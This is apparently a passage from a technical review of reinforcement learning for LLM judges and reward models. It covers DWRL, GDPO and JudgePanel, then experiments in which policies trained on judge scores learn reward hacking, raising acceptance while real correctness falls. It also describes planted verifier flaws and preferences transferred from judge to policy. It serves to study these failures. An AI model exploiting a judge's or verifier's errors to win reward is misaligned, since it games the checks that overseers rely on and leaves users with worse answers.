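Judging one answer at a time avoids order bias. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that reads a single answer and writes a critique. The score is the probability that the judge then gives to the token "Yes" in response to a fixed question about whether the answer is good. The method (called DWRL, and Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization in a later version) derives its advantages from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences rather than from a reward of 0 or 1.

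For a given pair, let $p^+$ be the probability of "Yes" for the labelled winner, averaged over the critiques that the judge might write, and $p^-$ the same for the loser. If the score in the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of this probability, the judge's chance of agreeing with the label is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^+ \succ y^-)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

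$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\nabla\log p^+ + \frac{p^+\nabla\log p^+ + p^-\nabla\log p^-}{p^+ + p^-} = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\big(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\big)$$

The fraction in front of the brackets is the misalignment weight. It is the probability that the judge currently gives to the *wrong* ranking, so it measures disagreement between the judge and the label. It says nothing about a gap between the label and real quality, which is the problem of reward misalignment. (The paper's formula for estimating the weight has the winner's score on top, but the derivation requires the loser's.)

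The weight is largest where a wrong label does most harm. If the judge gives the labelled winner 0.1 and the loser 0.8, the weight is 0.89. If the scores are reversed, it is 0.11. This is sensible when the labels are right, because it concentrates training on pairs that the judge hasn't learned. But when a label is wrong and the judge ranks the pair correctly anyway, that pair gets eight times the weight of a correctly labelled pair that the judge ranks correctly with the same confidence.

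The second weight compares critiques of the same answer. Because $p$ is an average over critiques, its gradient is an average too, and with $n$ sampled critiques $o_1, \dots, o_n$ it is possible to estimate

$$\nabla\log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \big(\nabla\log q_i + \nabla\log\pi(o_i)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{q_i}{q_1 + \dots + q_n}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of "Yes" after critique $o_i$, and $\pi(o_i)$ is the probability that the judge writes that critique. The first part of each bracket trains the scoring and the second trains the critiques. For the critiques, Feng and colleagues subtract the average weight to get an advantage, which they then multiply by the misalignment weight:

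$$A_i = \omega_i - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{n\,\bar{q}}$$

In the last expression, $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the $q_i$. DWRL and GRPO both centre the scores, but DWRL then divides by their mean instead of their standard deviation. If four critiques of the winner lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The signs reverse for critiques of the loser.

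This scaling largely avoids the noise problem of normalised advantages. With scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80, GRPO turns the 0.01 differences from the mean into advantages of ±1.41, while DWRL gives advantages of about ±0.003. DWRL can still exaggerate small differences when all the scores are close to zero, because the mean is then small too.

The experiments trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of three sets of pairs, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and maths. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B, the model used in the ablations.

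| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar model that also reads critiques by the untrained model | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Pairwise judge, GRPO | 63.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Pointwise judge, GRPO | 55.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DWRL | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| DWRL without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

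The GRPO judges are a poor baseline for comparison. Feng and colleagues report any accuracy below 50% as 50% and say that formatting errors usually caused such results, so the scores of 50.0% mean that the baseline failed. They argue that formatting isn't the whole explanation, because the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which had supervised training first, scored only 55.0% on the maths pairs. But Xu and colleagues also had systematic trouble with the output format of a related RM-R1 judge.

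The scalar model is a fairer comparison. DWRL beat it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Individual gains at the lower end are within sampling error on test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs, but 12 out of 12 is unlikely to be luck. (The exact size is less certain in places: for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper gives the maths score as 85.4 in one table and 87.6 in another.)

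Removing the misalignment weight left DWRL far below the scalar model on two of the three datasets, probably because the loss has no lower bound without it. The judge can then keep lowering the loss by driving $p^-$ towards zero on pairs it already ranks correctly, and these pairs outweigh the rest in training. The weight applies to a whole pair, so it can't turn a bad critique into a good one, but it evidently can determine whether training works.

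To test whether DWRL improves the quality of the critiques, Feng and colleagues compare it with the scalar model that reads critiques written by the untrained model. The trained model's critiques help more with predicting the label, but a critique that leads to "Yes" for the labelled winner gets the same reward whether its reasons are good or bad.

One critique printed in the paper gives weak reasons for its score. The judge rates the harmlessness of instructions for making a cappuccino at 8 out of 10. Its stated reasons are that the answer doesn't explain how to froth the milk or give the ratio of coffee to milk, neither of which has anything to do with harm. The answer still ended up ahead of its rival, which only suggested a website, so the pair counts as a success. The critique in a maths example is much better. The judge solves the problem itself and correctly finds that an answer of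 22 should have been $11\sqrt{2}$. The study measured only the accuracy of verdicts, so the proportion of sound critiques is unknown.

### Normalising each reward separately

Judges often train on several rewards at once, such as rewards for the verdict, the rationale and the format. Researchers usually add these up before GRPO normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. With two rewards of 0 or 1 and two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so a rollout that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as one that earns only one.

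GDPO normalises first and adds afterwards. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, rollout $i$ gets

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

The means and standard deviations are those of the group. A second normalisation over the whole batch then keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. In the example, the rollout that succeeds at both tasks now gets +2 before the batch normalisation.

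In another of the paper's examples, three rollouts each earn exactly one of two rewards. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and sum to zero for every rollout. The example therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO would preserve the difference. If a judge's group contained only right verdicts with bad rationales and wrong verdicts with good ones, both algorithms would give every rollout zero advantage.

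The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, whether the output had the required structure. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
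| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The third row shows that removing the standard deviation does not always help. In the CRISPR experiment, that change corrected a judge's overconfidence without reducing accuracy. Here accuracy barely changed, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the correctness reward has a larger scale than the format reward. In a group of four where the calls are equally good and only one output has the right format, that output's centred reward is 0.75, compared with up to 3 in a group split evenly between the best and worst calls. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the two kinds of group to a similar size, and without it the correctness reward dominates.

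GDPO's improvement over GRPO was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format compliance. The study measured task accuracy, format compliance and training stability. All its rewards came from rules rather than a judge, and the policy it trained was not a judge either.

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can amplify noise in a judge's graded scores. For example, four rollouts might earn verdict rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, while a checking model scores their rationales 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the two rollouts with correct verdicts get advantages of +0.99 and +1.01. Under GDPO they get +1 and +2.41 before the batch step, because GDPO makes a difference of 0.01 between rationales count as much as the verdict. If that difference is noise, so is most of the second rollout's extra advantage.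 GDPO therefore suits rewards from exact checkers better than closely spaced scores from a model.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues compared changing the advantages with changing the reward. They trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for the right answer and one for keeping to the limit. Under both algorithms, the 1.5-billion-parameter model quickly learned to write short answers while its correctness fell. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct did help.

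On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% before training. Training with the original rewards lowered this to 50.2% under GRPO and 53.1% under GDPO. With the conditional reward, the model scored 53.3% under GRPO and 57.7% under GDPO. Changing the reward gained 3.1 and 4.6 points, slightly more than the 2.9 and 4.4 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO. The conditional reward also let more answers exceed the length limit, 12.3% instead of 0.2% under GDPO. R1-Reward uses a similar condition, rewarding consistency only when the verdict is correct.

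### A judge with four rewards

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use GDPO to train a 14-billion-parameter judge based on Qwen3. The judge writes a whole panel discussion by itself. Three speakers assess the answers independently, discuss them if they disagree, and leave the decision to a final judge if they still can't agree. In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry if 5 shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One speaker prefers the clearer answer. Another points out that shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are equally wrong. The first speaker acknowledges the point and becomes less confident but keeps the same verdict, so the final judge decides, declaring a tie.

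The judge first learns this format from about 8,500 discussions between several strong models. Qian and colleagues kept only discussions whose verdict matched the human label, a filter that lets lucky verdicts through in the same way as a verdict reward. Reinforcement learning then uses four rewards:

- a graded reward for the outcome, which depends on whether an error arose in the first assessments, the discussion or the final decision
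- a reward for discussions in which speakers revise their positions and reach the right verdict
- a reward for holding a discussion only when it helps, with the largest penalty for turning a correct majority into a wrong verdict
- a reward for the required format

These rewards improve at different speeds. The format was nearly perfect after about 50 steps, while the others were still rising. Fixed weights leave an almost perfect reward with too much influence under GDPO: if seven of eight rollouts have the right format, the eighth gets −2.65 from the format term alone. Qian and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. Each reward has a target $\rho_k$, and the algorithm regularly compares it with the batch average $\bar{R}_k$:

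$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\big(1 + \alpha(\rho_k - \bar{R}_k)\big), \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = \beta w_k + (1-\beta)\tilde{w}_k$$

A reward below its target gains weight, and one above it loses weight more slowly, because $\alpha$ is larger in the first case. Upper and lower limits on $\tilde{w}_k$ keep any reward from dominating or disappearing, and $\beta$ smooths the changes. However, the rule doesn't account for why a reward is below its target, so if discussion quality scores stay low because the scoring is noisy or the target is unrealistic, their weight still rises, up to the limit.

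Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights worked better than fixed ones. Before benchmark-specific tuning, the judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, 91.3% on RewardBench and 87.5% on RM-Bench. The best other model compared, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, scored 67.1%, 89.9% and 85.2%. On JudgeBench, JudgePanel gave consistent verdicts in both orders for 82.6% of pairs and was right in both for 68.0%, compared with 72.0% and 53.0% for the DeepSeek model. These comparisons also reflect a newer base model, the panel discussions, the four rewards and the optimiser, so they don't isolate GDPO's contribution.

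Of the methods here, JudgePanel comes closest to rewarding the reasoning process, but its evaluation still relies on verdict accuracy and order consistency. Its discussion reward can also reward the mere appearance of deliberation. Because the judge writes every speaker's part, it can have one speaker start with the wrong verdict and then revise it, which would look like deliberation even if the judge's answer was fixed before the discussion began.

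## Experiments with a judge as the reward: how the trained model drifts

Once a judge's scores train another model, the answers it assesses change with every update. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

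Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In reward hacking, training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, so experiments use a gold evaluator instead. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger model from another family both grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. Hacking shows up as a divergence between the two score curves. A constant bias in either judge can't cause this, because it only moves a whole curve up or down. But the test can't detect a bias that both judges share, because a policy that exploits it raises both curves, whatever happens to quality.

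### Reasoning judges and a gold evaluator that failed

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring make safer rewards. The gold evaluator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Its scores also served as labels for training smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The main reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which mostly fixed their formatting.

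The finished judges then provided the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, no KL penalty and up to 1,200 steps. On 1,000 held-out prompts, the training judge's score climbed close to the maximum for nearly every policy, but the gold score depended on the training judge. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

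| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold model | 89.7 | similar hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | similar hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator was a poor predictor of whether training would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement still led to hacking, while a 4B judge with lower agreement seemed safe. Larger non-reasoning judges allowed the gold evaluator's scores to peak higher and decline later, much as Gao and colleagues had found for scalar reward models, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

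The high gold scores did not reflect real quality. When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that they all used the same strategy, which earned high scores without doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the gold evaluator's prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the evaluator still gave high scores.

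Other evaluators had the same weakness. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on that part than the Llama policy.

This is probably because imitation gave the small judge the gold model's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that exploited the small judge would then exploit the gold evaluator too. Judges trained with GRPO alone were trained on the gold model's scores but not its reasoning, so their weaknesses probably differed more from the gold model's, and the gold score revealed the hacking. For the 4B judge, imitation raised agreement only from 85.1 to 85.9 but completely changed the gold curve.

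The pattern also held for judges that compare answers in pairs, with each answer's reward equal to its share of wins in the group. The reasoning judge matched 94.8% of the gold labels, and the non-reasoning judge matched 90.0%. Only the policy trained under the reasoning judge kept a high gold score, and it did so by exploiting the evaluators.

### When a more accurate judge is a worse reward

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached what looks like the opposite result. On a creative writing task, they compared judges that reason, trained with GRPO on verdicts, with judges that only answer, trained by supervised fine-tuning. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on votes for Reddit stories, and it matched 79% of held-out vote-based labels. Its verdicts served as labels for Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion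 parameters.

The policies were trained with online direct preference optimisation, not GRPO. At each update, the policy writes two stories per prompt, the judge picks one, and the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. This method does not compute a group mean or standard deviation, so the experiment tests the judges but not any form of advantage scaling.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on held-out pairs at every size, but they usually did worse as rewards. The next table gives the Elo lead, on the gold evaluator's scale, of the best policy trained under the answer-only judge over the best one trained under the reasoning judge.

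| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run at step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

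A later checkpoint of the same judge could also be a worse reward. Over 300 steps of GRPO, a 4B reasoning judge improved from 59.7% to 82.3% accuracy. The step-250 checkpoint, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final checkpoint.

The gold evaluator behind these results was an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it may share more preferences with the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, and it preferred the answer-only story in 42, which is no better than chance. They also note that the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as response format, so comparing them can't show that reasoning made the difference.

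The two studies conflict less than they seem. The reasoning judges here were trained with GRPO and without imitation, like the GRPO-only judges that led to hacking in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the judges that led to the highest gold scores were also the most similar to the gold evaluator in how they learned. They either copied its reasoning or shared its format and training method. The gold scores may therefore partly reflect how closely a judge resembles the gold evaluator.

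A bonus meant to make the reasoning judges consistent across answer orders had no effect. It doubled the reward for correct verdicts when most of a judge's rollouts were right in both orders. Within the group for a single order, it therefore doubled either every correct reward or none, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy could be so misleading. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly. Judge A gives wrong verdicts on a random 20% of its answers. Judge B's only error is to accept every answer of one kind, which is always wrong and makes up 5% of the policy's initial output. B is initially right 95% of the time, and A 80%.

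Under A, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training favours correct answers. Under B, an answer of the flawed kind always earns 1, while any other attempt earns $0.30/0.95 \approx 0.32$ on average. The policy can write the flawed kind for any question, including those it can't answer correctly. Unless it quickly learns to solve the questions, these flawed answers come to dominate its output, and B's accuracy on that output falls from 95% towards zero.

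Real verifiers show similar shifts. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A benchmark of fixed answers can't show this drop. Raychev and colleagues hypothesise that a judge trained longer on such answers may rely more on cues that work only on them, but they did not examine the judges' reasoning.

### Acceptance without accuracy

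A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, which avoids the doubts about model-based gold evaluators. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems from GSM8K. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. It wrote no rationale, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Training ran for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

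The table shows the percentage of 200 held-out answers that the judge accepted, and the percentage that were correct, before training and at step 150.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B judge | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| 0.5B | correct answers | none | 33 → 32 |
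| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| 1.5B | correct answers | none | 61 → 65 |

Wang logged acceptance for 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, and it rose in all 11. No combination gained more than 3.7 percentage points in accuracy at any evaluation, averaged over its runs.

Training with a true reward for correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe can therefore improve that policy, but it did not do so with the judge's reward. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). Its lack of progress under a judge may be due to the short recipe or the small model, although the steep falls under weak judges still need another explanation.

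Accuracy during training overstated the policy's improvement. After 50 steps under a 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points. When the policy always chose its most likely next token, the gain was only 3.5 points and not statistically significant. Training had mostly shifted its samples towards the answers that were already most probable. The same happened under the true reward, so this early rise is not evidence of reward hacking or new ability.

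Wang found that judges that were better at separating correct from wrong answers before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of it (a rank correlation of −0.69). The initial rate of false acceptance predicted the final rate less well. For the 0.5B policy, three judges started by accepting 27% to 28% of wrong answers and ended at 76%, 86% and 89%. The best judge, with 7 billion parameters, still went from 16% to 47%.

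*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an even sharper decline in correctness. In its main experiment, GRPO raised a flawed verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell for all five random seeds, though each run sampled only 320 responses. The policy was already exploiting the verifier in 56.2% of its outputs before reinforcement learning began, so these runs measure how fast an existing exploit spreads, not how easily a policy discovers one.

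### Tied scores

A judge can also fail to separate the answers in a group. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with eight answers per question. A small judge marked each item of a rubric true or false, and a weighted sum of the marks became the reward. Depending on the judge and its instructions, 26% to 69% of the pairs of answers within a group received equal rewards. In 3% to 39% of groups, all eight rewards were equal, so GRPO had no signal.

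Partial ties matter too. In one of the paper's examples, six answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. GRPO gives them advantages of +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. The update mostly pushes the policy away from the worst answer and can't favour the best of the six tied answers over the others.

Having the judge give ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false marks reduced ties in all eight settings. Policies trained on ratings scored higher under the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger training judge, gpt-oss-20b, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though its ratings agreed less with the reference labels than its true-or-false marks did. This comparison of agreement is rough, because only ratings can be partly right.

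Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to finer distinctions, but one of their own results makes this less certain. For the larger policy on medical questions, gpt-oss-20b produced ties in 35% of pairs when it wrote a critique first and in 69% when it gave only a verdict, yet the two resulting policies scored almost the same on the HealthBench medical benchmark (0.261 and 0.262). Fewer ties can help only if the extra distinctions reflect differences in quality. If they are noise, GRPO's normalisation can magnify them.

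### Preferences that pass through scores

A judge can influence a policy beyond the task being scored. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a preference for one animal, either in their instructions or by fine-tuning. The policy had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote only lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the rules blocked the animals' names. The judge, a copy of the same starting model, scored each list by the likelihood it assigned to that list, rather than by writing a verdict. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 80 steps.

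The researchers compared each policy with a matching one trained under a judge that preferred another animal, so that changes common to both would cancel out. Two of the 48 settings failed a validity check. In 17 of the other 46, the policy's preferences moved detectably towards its judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal named in sampled answers changed in only two of the settings tested.

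To find the cause, Kim and Choi split the reward into a part on which the two judges agreed and a part on which they differed. Removing only the second part, which made up a few per cent of the reward's variance, eliminated the transfer in both settings they tested. Replacing the scores with their ranks had no detectable effect, so the order of the answers was enough to transfer the preference. An advantage method that preserves this order would therefore be unlikely to stop the transfer.

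The transfer seems to need a close match between the judge and the policy. The study did not detect it in any setting with a judge from another model family, or with 8-billion-parameter judges from either family. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the policy's preferences shifted at some point in training in seven of 12 settings, though not always towards the judge's. In four of those seven, the policy's answers shifted too. Transfer is a separate risk from reward hacking, since a policy can pick up a judge's preference without exploiting any error in how the judge assesses the task.

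### When a cheap judge is good enough

The main opposing result comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions, using GRPO with eight rollouts, advantages divided by the standard deviation, and no effective KL penalty. During training, judges scored answers against expert rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were not used in training, then graded the finished policies.

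The table shows some of the results for the hard part of HealthBench. F1 measures agreement with the gold evaluators, and all values are multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83 | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
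| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65 | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 54 | 21 | 12 | 3 |

Most judges led to large improvements, and a less accurate judge often did as well as a more accurate one. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 as a gold evaluator. Averaged over the three subjects, the 8B policies trained with Gemma improved 95% as much as those trained with the best judge in each comparison. This fits the other evidence that benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably predict which judges work best as rewards.

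The results from Plesner and colleagues are weaker evidence that erroneous rewards are harmless. Qwen3 8B agreed with the gold evaluators as well as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every policy trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge scored lower after training than before. Plesner and colleagues found no cause for the decline. On the broader set of medical questions, seven of the eleven 1.7B policies also scored lower than the untrained model, while all but one of the 8B policies scored higher.

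The study did not test specifically for reward hacking or run controlled repeats with different random seeds. Under every judge, the average answer to the legal and financial questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The extra text could be useful detail, or padding that both the training judges and the gold evaluators reward.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

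Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves much of the disagreement. As the model in *Rate or Fate?* predicts, random errors slow learning but don't change its direction as long as the verifier accepts good answers more often than bad ones.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which shares three authors with the cheap-verifier study, had already tested this on programming tasks. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, 0.869 with 30% wrong, and 0.781 with 50% wrong. At 50% the verdicts are random, so 0.781 is roughly the score from training with no information. Relative to that baseline, training with 30% errors kept about four fifths of the gain achieved with 5% errors, although each setting was run with only one random seed.

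Where the random errors fall also matters. *Checking the Checkers* reports that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's formula may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal and the advantages at zero. With individual errors at 10%, such a group has a 57% chance of containing at least one error, and a single false 0 strongly discourages a correct answer.

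The errors of real judges did more harm. According to the same review, a model trained on verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 on unit tests, compared with 0.871 for one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. If those runs are comparable with the noise experiments, the smaller judge's verdicts were a worse reward than random ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors. They planted errors in an exact checker for arithmetic problems and trained two policies, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using DAPO. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost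 every wrong answer by step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean reward, 64.3% with one planted trigger word and 0.6% with another. The seemingly harmless choice of word mattered because the second was associated with a worse way of solving the problems. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread, since its average advantage was too low. An exploit has to earn more reward than an honest attempt, so the same flaw is probably more dangerous on tasks that the policy usually fails.

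The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer could cause collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. Egashira and colleagues found similar results with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation.

The policy also has to find the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compares how often a policy runs into a judge's errors before training with how much it exploits them over 300 GRPO steps. One of its judges had a deliberate flaw. A policy seeded with the relevant kind of answer exploited that flaw from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited it. Chance also matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, training against one judge collapsed in five of ten runs that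 differed only in their random seeds.

Several features of the cheap-verifier study would keep such exploits rare. Its rubrics averaged 11 to 18 criteria per task, which helps cancel random errors. If a judge is right on 80% of 12 equally weighted criteria and its errors are independent, the total score's error has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a single criterion. Specific criteria may also leave less room for a general bias. Rubrics don't guarantee this. The rubric-guided judge in the experiments by Liu and colleagues led to hacking, although it used the rubric to choose one overall score.

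Shared errors could also hide real exploits. Three gold evaluators from different companies are better than one, but *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the verdicts of nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes.

Training time differed too. Plesner and colleagues assessed policies after about 100 training steps on medical questions and 50 on the others. The policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b improved slowly for at least 700 steps before their scores jumped. They used a fifth of the learning rate, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but the shorter runs may have ended before a similar exploit could emerge.

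## Experiments on advantage fixes under a learned reward

A new advantage formula can make a policy's reward rise faster without improving its answers, so tests of these formulas have to compare the training reward with a gold evaluator's scores, preferably over the whole run. Most of the experiments below use scalar reward models instead of judges that write rationales. Most of the formulas need only one score per rollout, so developers could also apply them to a judge's scores, but the results may not carry over to judges.

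### Removing the scale or keeping only the ranks

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give too much weight to small, noisy differences in score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing this division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a scalar reward model of the same size. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, then compared each trained policy's answers with a baseline model's.

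This test used three rewards. The first was the reward model's quality score alone. The second multiplied that score by the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other rollout. The third, called Darling, multiplied the quality score by the share of other rollouts that a classifier considered different in meaning. The table shows the scores with the division and, after the arrow, without it. Distinct answers are the policy's answers to the same prompt that differ in meaning.

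| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine scores improved. The one decline, on Arena-Hard, is well within that benchmark's 3-to-4-point margin of error. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with exact rewards, which fits the explanation that the division mainly amplifies noise.

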